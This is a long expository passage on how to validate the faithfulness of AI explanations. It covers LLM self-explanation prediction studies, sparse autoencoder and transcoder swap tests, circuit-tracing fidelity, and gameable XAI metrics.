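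### Can one language model predict another from its explanations?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 language models yes-or-no questions about real or realistic cases, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to quit. The questions came from seven datasets, including one of moral dilemmas. Each model answered and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted the model's answer about a similar case. Except in the moral dilemmas, the two cases differed in at most two features.

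The predictors always saw the first case and the model's answer to it, and they made one forecast with the explanation and one without. Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of cases and reported the normalised gain averaged over the predictors.

| Model explaining itself | Correct forecasts without explanation | With explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% |
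| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% |

Each of the 18 models' explanations helped the predictors on average, by 11% to 37%. Very small models explained themselves poorly, but beyond a modest size, larger models were not consistently better. The gain also varied by dataset, from 43% on a diabetes dataset to 6% on the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations increased the predictors' errors by 30%.

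One moral dilemma shows how an explanation can mislead. A self-driving car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, so it sacrificed the men both times. For the ten models listed in this analysis, all five predictors were wrong in 6% to 15% of cases despite seeing the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations "highly misleading", which is too strong for some of them, because the predictors might also have been wrong without the explanation.

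### How much of the gain is about the model?

Some of the improvement may come from correcting the predictors' tendency to forecast changes that don't happen. When a model's answer stayed the same from one case to the next, Qwen3-32B wrongly forecast a change 38.8% of the time without explanations and 20.4% with them. The other four predictors made the same kind of mistake. An explanation could reduce this error by showing what the model's answer depended on, but almost any argument for the first answer might also have led the predictors to forecast no change.

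Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain with own explanations | Gain with another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were consistently better than those from other models. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models know something about themselves that outsiders can't see. But most of the benefit did not depend on that self-knowledge, since 88% to 95% of the gain remained when another model wrote the explanation.

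However, a borrowed explanation is not a placebo, because two models that give the same answer about the same patient may do so for the same reasons, and the explanation could then be true of both. A test closer to a placebo would give the predictors the model's own explanation for a different patient, as Lukassen and colleagues did with different weeks of electricity use.

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) found a similar pattern with questions about passages from Wikipedia. GPT-5-mini predicted how three smaller models would answer a second question about the same passage. Seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning on the first question raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while a short explanation written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4. Quoting the sentence that had most influenced the answer raised it by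 10 to 17 points, but quoting the most important word made almost no difference.

The reasoning probably helped so much because it covered a passage that the second question also relied on. In one case it included the fact that the passage didn't mention an "Office of Eastern Medicine", so GPT-5-mini could predict that the model would decline to give the office's founding date. When Hong and Roth used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, the average gain was still 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama itself. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from information that helped predict any of these models.

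### Results that point the other way

Explanations may help less on more varied tasks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations from two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, with five predictors ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The original models' explanations did not help any of the predictors. After further training, the models' explanations helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones less accurate. These explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would change the models' behaviour, and many of those claims were wrong.

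This doesn't directly contradict Mayne and colleagues, because the models and tasks differed. A model that sorts patients by a few listed features can often describe a simple rule that also applies to the next patient, but its behaviour in an open-ended conversation may depend on far more than a short explanation can include.

A correct prediction is also harder to define when the output is free text. Nobody can predict every word of a news summary, so *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) tests whether an explanation narrows the possible outputs, for example to summaries that mention the opening ceremony. An explanation can pass this test and still leave most of the output unpredictable.

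### Do simulated users have biases?

An agent trained from scratch, like Chen and colleagues', learns whatever connects the explanation to the right answer. Fatigue, a confident tone and prior opinions about debt don't affect it, so the test avoids users' confirmation bias. But the agent can also process more information than people can. It took in 1,000 explanations at once, while the researchers had to turn them into charts for people. Chen and colleagues therefore warn against reading an agent's accuracy as an estimate of how well people will do.

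Language models learned from human writing, but they also have biases of their own. In Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), two language models predicted how other models would answer reworded trivia questions. Seeing an explanation made them less likely to predict that the original answer would stay the same, especially when that answer was wrong. Mayne and colleagues' predictors had the opposite bias and expected too many changes. Part of an explanation's score can therefore come from correcting a bias that the intended human users don't have.

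Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for the weaker of Hong and Roth's two predictors and 15 for the stronger. The predictors could decline to guess, so some of this gain may come from guessing more often. Without explanations, the weaker one was right only 40.5% of the time on one set of yes-or-no questions, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The 28 people who did a smaller version of the task improved only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. They answered the same question again after reading the explanation, so some of the added confidence may have come from having more time to think. Some people changed a right forecast to a wrong one because of a convincing but irrelevant detail.

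Both people and language models can fall for such details, but in a prediction test, researchers compare each forecast with what the model being explained actually did, so an explanation that persuades someone of the wrong answer lowers the score. This protection comes from checking against a right answer, so it works equally well with human participants. Replacing them with a program mainly makes the test cheaper and easier to repeat.

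Researchers can reintroduce their own bias through their choice of predictor. In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations removed about 34% of the errors when Qwen3-32B was the predictor, but only 23% when Gemini 3 Flash was. The trained explanations in *Would this change your answer?* helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, so a developer could report a benefit by using only weak predictors. Averaging over several predictors could hide that reversal, so researchers should also publish the result for each one.

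## What does fidelity cost when the explanation runs in place of a language model?

When a predictor reads explanations, its own biases affect the result. Researchers can test an explanation without a predictor if the explanation can do the work of one part of a language model. They replace that part with the explanation and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting text. Nobody reads the explanation, so a persuasive tone can't improve the result.

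### Turning a model's activity into features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. After each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers (2,304 of them in Google's small model Gemma-2-2B). A single number rarely has a clear meaning. One common theory is that the model stores each concept as a pattern spread across the whole list, and that it stores more concepts than the list has numbers.

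A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite the list as a sum of such patterns:

activity ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each z is the strength of that feature for the current token. An autoencoder can have millions of features, but training pushes nearly all the z values to zero for any one token. Researchers look at the texts in which a feature is active and give it a label, such as "mentions of living rooms".

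A transcoder has similar parts to a sparse autoencoder but imitates a computation. It takes the input of one of the model's feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, and predicts the block's output using a few active features. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* reports that they did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. Replacing the original blocks with transcoders produces a replacement model.

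### What a score of 95% leaves out

A language model's loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the loss is 3.0 originally, 10.0 with one part removed, and 3.35 with the explanation in that part's place. Then

loss recovered = (loss with the part removed − loss with the explanation) / (loss with the part removed − original loss)

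= (10.0 − 3.35) / (10.0 − 3.0) = 0.95

The increase in loss looks larger when expressed as perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty. It rises from 20.1 to 28.5, an increase of about 42%.

The score is high mainly because removing the part raises the loss so much. Researchers usually remove a part by setting its activity to zero, which can give the later layers input unlike anything they saw in training. If researchers set it to its average activity instead and the loss rose only to 5.0, the same explanation would score (5.0 − 3.35) / (5.0 − 3.0), or 82.5%.

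Loss recovered has the same weakness as Rosenfeld's performance gap. Both compare the task performance of two models, so errors can cancel, as in this example with two tokens.

| | Original model | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right first token | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Probability of the right second token | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Average loss | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The loss recovered is 100%, although one probability halved and the other doubled. Researchers can detect these changes with the KL divergence, which compares all the probabilities the two models give and is zero only if those probabilities are identical.

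### Fewer active features or a lower loss

An autoencoder usually copies the model's activity better if more features can be active at once, but a person then has more features to read. Researchers train autoencoders with different limits and plot the loss against the average number of active features. The best combinations form a Pareto frontier, and developers of a new design try to show that it improves on this frontier.

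Both ends of the curve are uninformative. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, reproduces the activity perfectly when it uses about as many active components as there are numbers in the activity, but this doesn't make the activity any easier to understand. At the other end, an autoencoder with unlimited features could have a separate feature for every possible state of the model. It would reach perfect fidelity with one active feature per token, but only by acting as a lookup table.

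### GPT-4 with a tenth of its training

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI ran the best-known swap test, using an autoencoder with 16 million features on the activity of one late layer of GPT-4. Its loss recovered was 98.2%, but the researchers considered such scores too generous, because zeroing the activity does so much damage that even a very poor explanation can score well. They instead estimated how much training compute a language model would need to match GPT-4's loss with the autoencoder in place. Their estimate was 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

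Both figures measure the same increase in loss. Loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so a small increase corresponds to a large cut in compute. The second figure is easier to interpret because a developer knows what 90% of the training compute costs. But it still depends on average loss, and the altered GPT-4 may not make the same mistakes as a model trained with less compute.

Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models need larger autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction error with the same number of active features. A given level of fidelity could therefore become harder to reach as models improve.

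### Does a lower loss mean better features?

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs on eight measures. A design's position on the frontier did not reliably predict its results on other tasks. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn general and specific features together, recovered less of the loss than two leading designs. Yet with roughly 40 to 200 active features, they did best on five of the eight measures.

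One reason is a fault called feature absorption. Suppose one feature is active for words that start with S and another for the word "snake". Both should be active for "snake", but the autoencoder can leave the first one off. This improves its count of active features and needn't change the loss, but it makes the label "starts with S" false for some words. In most designs, larger autoencoders recovered more of the loss but had worse absorption.

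Some of the other measures have turned out to be unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the suite's tests and advised against using two of them, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal. When the tests removed 500 features at a time, both scores fell as the autoencoders trained, as if training made them worse. Matryoshka's lead on those two tests is therefore weak evidence of an advantage, although its leads on absorption and the remaining two measures may be real.

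Chanin also compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, training each three times. Only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Reconstruction error is therefore the most precise measure available, which may be one reason developers keep using it. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), a paper from October, still scores new autoencoders with the suite, though it replaces one test with an improved version that uses 113 tasks instead of five datasets.

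### A contest with simple methods

Those 113 tasks come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), who tested whether features help with the practical job of probing. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a fact from a model's activity, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. The researchers trained probes on the features of Gemma-2-9B and compared them with five ordinary methods, such as logistic regression, that used the raw activity.

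Researchers imitated an engineer who picks whichever probe does best on validation data and then uses it on new cases. When feature-based probes were added to the choices, the engineer picked them for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on new cases fell slightly. The features also gave no benefit on average when training data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, and they often did worse when the new texts differed from the training texts.

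Like explanations calculated from a loan file, these features could help only by making existing information easier to use, and in these tests simple methods used that information just as well. The labels did have some use, because on two of three tasks with altered texts, a language model ranked the features by relevance from their labels, and a probe with only the top feature did better than one with eight. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that features may be useful for other jobs.

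### Random features as a placebo

An autoencoder with random parts can serve much like a placebo explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed some parts at random values and trained the rest. The table gives their results for one design on Gemma-2-2B.

| Version | Variation in activity explained | Concept detection, one feature | Concept detection, five features | Editing facts |
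|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Patterns kept near random starting points | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Patterns fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Detectors fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

In the editing test, researchers change features so that, for example, the model places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French. Guessing would score 0.5 on concept detection.

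Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the random versions match the trained autoencoder, because they take the best random version for each test. The random versions that did best at detecting concepts and at editing were each poor at the other task. With five features, the trained autoencoder scored at least 0.05 higher than every random version. Still, a score of 0.72 means much less when a partly random autoencoder can get 0.69.

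The version "near random starting points" still lets training change each pattern. Korznikov and colleagues required each pattern to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a pattern can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction that training favours at right angles to the starting point. Raising the requirement to 0.95 lowers that limit to about 0.31. Concept detection then fell only from 0.659 to 0.637, and editing from 0.728 to 0.681. Much of the performance on these two tests therefore doesn't depend on learning new patterns.

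They also trained four autoencoder designs on artificial activity made from 3,200 known patterns, some far more common than others. All four explained 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the patterns and the fourth recovered 43%, almost all of them common ones. If autoencoders for real models behave the same way, an explanation could score well on average in a swap test while omitting most rare concepts.

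### Replacing every block at once

The GPT-4 test replaced the activity at one layer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic replaced every feed-forward block in an 18-layer language model with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can also contribute to the outputs of later blocks. Their largest version, with 10 million features, chose the same next token as the original model for 50% of test prompts.

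The test used only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, to avoid trivial cases. Because the original was right on every prompt, the replacement model was right exactly when the two agreed, so the disagreement rate and the performance gap were both 50 percentage points. The replacement model would probably agree more often on ordinary text, since many tokens are easy to predict.

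On average, about 88 features were active per token, and the reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model, the error was 21.7% with 30 million features, 235 of them active per token. Errors in early blocks also change the input to later blocks, so errors can build up through the network.

### Hiding the error in the remainder

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model by adding back the difference between each original block's output and the transcoders' version. They also keep the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* calls the result a local replacement model, as opposed to a full one, which runs without corrections.

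The local version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but this perfect fidelity isn't evidence about the features. It would hold even if no feature were ever active, because the corrections would supply the blocks' entire output. Ameisen and colleagues therefore estimate how much of the influence on the output can be traced back through features to the prompt rather than to a correction. In one example, the share was 61% with cross-layer transcoders and 37% with transcoders that each covered a single layer.

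The corrections sometimes contain nearly everything researchers want to explain. When Haiku refused a request for malware that was written in scrambled letters, corrections made up almost everything the method found on the scrambled words, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. Keeping attention patterns fixed can also leave the reason for an answer unexplained. On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Haiku chose option B, 1945. The explanation showed that the model copied the letter beside the right answer, but not how it identified that answer.

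Even without errors, a replacement model can reach the right output through different steps from the original model. Suppose an early block recognises a city, and a later block uses that to work out the country. A single cross-layer feature could detect the city's name and supply both results, which uses one fewer active feature but omits the step from city to country. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, a LessWrong post, demonstrates this shortcut in a toy model with a known computation and reports preliminary signs of it in real language models.

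Researchers can look for such shortcuts by changing a feature in the original model and checking what happens. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Predictions for the whole pattern of activity were reasonably good one layer after a change but much worse many layers later. According to Neuronpedia, which hosts tools for this research, groups from several organisations have since replicated and extended the method.

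### Circuit scores depend on how parts are removed

Some explanations keep the model's original parts and claim that a small set of them, called a circuit, does a particular task. To test the claim, researchers disable everything outside the circuit and check whether the model still does the task. The result depends on what they put in place of the disabled activity. In one invented example, the full model gives the right answer a score 4.0 points higher than the wrong one.

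| Replacement for activity outside the circuit | Lead of the right answer | Share of the original lead |
|---|---|---|
| Average over many prompts | 3.6 | 90% |
| Activity from a different prompt | 2.8 | 70% |
| Zero | 1.0 | 25% |

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define such a test. Researchers choose how large the parts are, whether to disable the parts or the connections between them, what value to put in their place, and which token positions to change. They also choose whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. No two of the earlier studies that the paper compares made the same six choices. A circuit that scores 90% in one study may therefore be no more faithful than one that scores 70% in another.

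Errors can cancel here as well. If the circuit leaves out a part that pushes against the right answer, the lead may grow to 4.4, or 110% of the original. If the full model's lead is always 4.0, and the circuit's is 5.0 on half of the prompts and 3.0 on the other half, the average score is 100%, but the average size of the error on each prompt is 1.0.

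## How could such a metric be validated?

A circuit's fidelity score depends on what researchers substitute for the activity they disable, and different fidelity scores for ordinary explanations can disagree just as much. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) scored three explanation methods on a digit-recognition network. One method ranked first on one fidelity score and last on another. A company that relied on the wrong score would show its users the less faithful explanations.

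Researchers have many metrics to choose from. At the seminar that Stumpf and colleagues report on, Timo Speith said he had counted nearly 250 properties proposed in 160 publications for evaluating XAI systems. To validate a metric, researchers have to show that it measures what it is meant to measure. They can test it on explanations they know to be true, check that it responds sensibly to changes, try to cheat it, and compare its results with results from people.

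### Explanations known to be true

Researchers can read the true explanation of an answer directly from a transparent model, which they can't do with most black boxes. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, used decision trees. A tree checks one pixel at a time, so its path to an answer shows which pixels it used.

The researchers trained decision trees on two sets of 52,000 artificial images of circles, squares and crosses, one with black backgrounds and the other with textured backgrounds. Each tree had to predict a number that depended on how many of each shape an image contained. For 2,000 test images per set, the researchers marked the pixels on the tree's path as important and scored these explanations with four fidelity metrics.

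| Metric | What it measures | Score for a perfect explanation, according to the study | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | Correlation between the importance removed and the change in output, as changes accumulate | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | The same, changing one region at a time | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | Average fall in output as regions disappear, most important first | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
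| Infidelity | Average squared error in the predicted change | 0 | 0 to 481 | 3 to 48 billion |

The first three rows are averages, and the last is the range across images. The abstract reports a 30% error for the best metric, but 0.79 is only 21% short of 1. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the four metrics is reliable enough for real use.

The drop from 0.79 to 0.30 is good evidence for that conclusion. These metrics alter parts of the image, often by blacking them out. A black patch looks normal on a black background but strange on a textured one, so the trees had to respond to unfamiliar images when the background was textured. The explanations came from the trees' own paths in both sets, so they had not become less true.

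A score below 1 is weaker evidence. A tree's path shows which pixels it checked, but not how much each one mattered for this image. The researchers took each pixel's importance from the impurity criterion, which measures how well a question separates the training data. A pixel can separate the training data well and still make little difference to one image's answer, so a score below 1 may sometimes be correct. Region Perturbation also has no natural maximum of 1 here. The trees' outputs had to lie between −0.92 and 0.92, so an output of 0 could fall by at most 0.92.

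The researchers also scored only true explanations. A score of 0.79 would be useful only if false explanations scored much lower, such as 0.2. The test of AXE on models that secretly used race or sex was stronger in this respect because it compared the true explanation with a false one.

Known-answer tests should include models that are hard to explain. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes a model that uses one input when another would work equally well. A test that removes the first input and retrains the model, as ROAR does, will wrongly reject the true explanation. Real data often contain such redundant inputs.

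The known answer also has to describe which features the model uses. Hedström and colleagues warn that even when researchers know which features of an artificial dataset matter, a model trained on it may use others. For example, a network trained to count circles might respond to curved edges.

### Small changes and serious damage

Hedström and colleagues argue that without a true explanation to compare against, nobody can check a metric's validity, or whether it measures the intended quality. Researchers can still check its reliability, or whether it gives similar results under similar conditions. Their framework, MetaQuantus, tests whether a metric's scores stay similar after trivial changes and shift after damaging ones.

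Researchers change either the model's input or its internal parameters. A change counts as minor if the output stays practically the same:

|original output − new output| ≤ ε

where ε is a very small number. The metric's score should then hardly move. After a disruptive change, such as replacing the parameters with random numbers, the score should change clearly.

Suppose the lender's explanation has a fidelity score of 0.80. If the lender adds one dollar to every applicant's income and the black box's outputs barely change, a new score of 0.79 is fine but 0.45 is not. If the lender scrambles the black box, keeps the old explanation and still gets 0.80, the metric is probably ignoring the black box.

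The test depends on the lender keeping the old explanation, because a new explanation produced for the scrambled model may be just as faithful as the old one was to the original model. For example, even if a decision tree's questions are random, the path through the tree still explains each answer. A correct fidelity metric would then give both explanations a perfect score, and a test that required different scores would wrongly fail the metric.

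A metric could also pass both checks without measuring fidelity. Suppose it measures only how concentrated a heat map is. Minor changes would barely alter the map, so the score would stay about the same. Scrambling the network might spread the colour over the whole image, which would change the score.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues report that Hedström's team applied the framework to ten fidelity metrics. Pixel Flipping, which removes single pixels in order of importance and tracks the output, did best, though not perfectly. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object that tests like the framework's depend on rules researchers have to assume, and that different teams assume different rules. Known-answer tests avoid some of these assumptions, so it makes sense to run both kinds of test.

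### Raising the score without improving the explanation

Developers who compete on a score will look for ways to raise it. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how easily they could do so with comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the tests that remove or keep the marked words. If a model has confidence c in its answer to a whole text, then

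comprehensiveness = c − confidence without the marked words

sufficiency = confidence with only the marked words − c

The usual sign of sufficiency is reversed here, so that a high score is good for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. If a model is 70% confident that a film review is positive, and 40% confident after the marked words are removed, comprehensiveness is 0.3.

Because a text with words missing looks different from a normal text, the researchers could train a detector to distinguish whole reviews, marked words alone, and reviews without their marked words. They then put a wrapper around the original model. The wrapper left the model's output unchanged when the detector recognised a whole review, but gave 100% confidence in the answer for marked words alone and 0% for a review without them. Comprehensiveness in the example then rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the maximum, although the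 explanation is the same.

The table gives the sum of the two scores on real film reviews. The sum can't exceed 1, because c cancels out and leaves only the difference between two confidence levels.

| How the words were chosen | Original model | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| At random | −0.05 | 0.77 |

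With attention weights, comprehensiveness alone rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the model's predictions on whole reviews did not change. Random words with the wrapper scored twice as high as LIME's words without it. The published figures for random words are identical for film reviews and a second dataset, which may be a copying error. However, the sum for random words also rose on three other datasets, by 0.66 to 0.96.

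Hsia and colleagues also gamed EVAL-X, a test designed to catch explanations that merely encode the answer. In this test, a separate model, trained on texts with random words hidden, predicts the right answer from the explanation alone. If its accuracy is much lower than the original model's, the explanation is suspect. The researchers built each explanation by taking the original model's answer and marking the words in the review that were most typical of that answer in the training data. These explanations contained nothing about how the model had reached its answer. With ten words marked, accuracy on EVAL-X was 83.7%, just within the permitted 10% drop from the original model's 92.5%. With 100 words, it was 92.4%.

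An honest developer would not build such a wrapper, but one who trains many models and keeps those with the best explanation scores could still end up with a model that merely behaves oddly on incomplete texts. Hsia and colleagues don't blame developers for pursuing a high score, since that is what a benchmark is for. Lowering the error on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, took real advances in computer vision. They object that explanation scores can rise without any such advance, though they leave open that someone may define a better score.

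### A leaderboard that lost touch with its users

Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, looked for similar damage on a real leaderboard. Systems in the HotpotQA contest answer a question and pick the Wikipedia sentences that support the answer. The leaderboard ranks them by how well their answers and sentences match the ones human annotators chose.

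The study had 75 online workers rate ten real systems and five artificial ones, such as a system with right answers and random sentences. Five people rated each system on 25 questions, judging, for instance, whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct. Most rank correlations (Kendall's τ) between the computed scores and people's ratings were below 0.5. The researchers also calculated the correlation for systems submitted within the same 12 months. It fell from moderately positive among early systems to weak or even negative among later ones.

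They take this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good once people make it their target. The evidence is suggestive but thin. With only ten real systems, each 12-month window probably held very few. If the later systems all had similar scores, the correlation could also have fallen without the score becoming a worse measure. The score never measured fidelity, because it compares a system's sentences with those that people would pick. Schuff's team deliberately set fidelity aside and studied only qualities that users can perceive.

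### Do higher scores go with better decisions?

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared computed scores with people's decisions instead of their ratings. They showed 320 lay participants images with a classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether each label was right. Most participants also saw one kind of explanation. Half of the participants judged images from ImageNet's 1,000 categories and the rest judged dog breeds. Each person's result came from 30 images, drawn from a pool in which the classifier had labeled only a third correctly.

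| Shown with the label and confidence | Correct, 1,000 categories | Correct, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Heat map of the most eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heat map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heat map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Similar images came first on the general task and second to last on dogs. The researchers found that three common scores for the heat maps correlated poorly with people's accuracy. One score checks whether the map's strongest point falls inside a box a person drew around the object, and the other two measure how much the map and the box overlap.

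The result is a good reason not to trust these three scores to predict benefit. But like the similar scores in the HIVE study, they don't measure fidelity, so the result isn't evidence against fidelity metrics.

Other comparisons reach similar conclusions. In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, Biessmann and Refiano (2019) measured people's responses to carefully controlled stimuli. They found that scores computed without people ranked the explanation methods inconsistently and did not reflect how useful the explanations were to people. Their later study, *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021), repeats this finding and advises against relying only on tests without people. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) proposes a human-centred evaluation framework, and its title suggests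 prediction as the criterion of understanding.

A newer study, *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), shows that the relation can even reverse. It compared seven metrics with six ratings that people gave to counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for a different output. In one dataset, explanations with higher diversity scores got lower satisfaction ratings. In another, diversity was among three metrics that correlated with higher ratings (0.37 to 0.52). The researchers conclude that the relations are specific to each dataset. However, with 42 correlations per dataset, about two would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no metric were related to any rating. Like the leaderboard study, this one measured what people thought of explanations, not whether the explanations helped them.

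### What six explanation methods can show

Suppose researchers score six explanation methods with a fidelity metric, test each method with users, and find a correlation of 0.7 between the scores and the users' accuracy. That looks like a success. To find the 95% interval, they first convert the correlation r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)] = ½ ln(1.7/0.3) = 0.867

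The margin of error depends on the number of methods, n:

1.96/√(n − 3) = 1.96/√3 = 1.13

The interval for z therefore runs from −0.26 to 2.00, which converts to correlations from −0.26 to 0.96. The metric could be almost perfect, or it could have a slight tendency to rank worse methods higher. With the same correlation of 0.7, the interval would exclude zero if there were at least nine methods, and everything below 0.5 if there were at least 41. More participants would make each method's result more accurate but would not increase n, the number of methods.

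Low correlations can mislead too. If the user study is noisy, even a perfect metric will correlate imperfectly with its results:

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of metric × reliability of user results)

Reliability here is the correlation between two repetitions of the same measurement. If reliability is 1 for the metric and 0.5 for the user results, a true correlation of 1 between them will appear as only about 0.71. With five raters per system, as in the leaderboard study, this noise could be considerable. Schuff and colleagues cite an earlier study in which noise is a less likely explanation for the weak correlation. Two human ratings correlated at 0.82 with each other, while the best of 11 computed scores reached only 0.39 with human ratings.

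### Why validate against people who may be biased?

Rosenfeld wanted objective metrics because he did not trust results from users. If he is right about users, it seems circular to reject a metric because its scores differ from their ratings. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that people may judge an explanation correct because it highlights the object they expected, even if the network used something else. A metric that matched their ratings perfectly would also score that explanation as correct.

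Researchers can break the circle more easily if they separate two claims. The first is that a metric measures fidelity, which they can test without people's approval by using models whose true explanation they have. The second is that explanations with higher scores help people. Testing this requires results from people, but ratings and total gains in accuracy are poor evidence because any explanation might have produced them.

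A better test of the metric, though not an established one, would be to compare it with the content effect from a placebo-controlled study, calculated separately for right and wrong advice. Researchers would calculate this effect for each explanation method and check whether methods that score higher on the metric have larger beneficial effects.

The data from Nguyen and colleagues allow a rough trial. Their heat map of the most eye-catching object came from a program that had no information about the classifier, so it can serve as a placebo for the other two heat maps. Compared with this placebo, GradCAM's content effect on accuracy was 0.5 percentage points for the 1,000 categories and −1.1 for dogs. For Extremal Perturbation, the effects were 1.8 and −5.0, and only the last was significant. A fidelity metric that ranked Extremal Perturbation above GradCAM would therefore match people's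 results for the 1,000 categories but not for dogs. The metric could still be right about fidelity, since the classifier was the same in both tasks and a faithful heat map may help people with one task and distract them from another.

Even if an explanation's content helps people, the benefit may come from facts about dogs or borrowers that have nothing to do with the model. To test whether people learn about the model, researchers should have them predict its output on new cases.

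The main practical objection is the number of judgements required. Detecting a content effect that raises accuracy from 60% to 70% takes about 350 independent judgements per group. Testing forty methods, each with its own placebo, would require 80 groups and 28,000 judgements. A large team could manage this with at least 1,400 people making 20 judgements each. Most content effects found so far have been smaller than ten points, and detecting them would take far more judgements.

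### Decide what the explanation is for

A known-answer test needs an answer, and the right answer can depend on why someone is asking. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that researchers should define the purpose of an explanation mathematically before they design a method or a metric. Their simplest example has an outcome Y and two inputs, where X₂ has no connection to Y:

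X₁ = Y − X₂

The best model adds the inputs, because X₁ + X₂ = Y. Suppose Y is 3 and X₂ is 2, so X₁ is 1 and the model correctly outputs 3. If X₂ really rises to 5, X₁ falls to −2 and the output is still 3. But if a researcher changes only the number entered for X₂, as fidelity tests do, the output rises to 6 and X₂ looks important.

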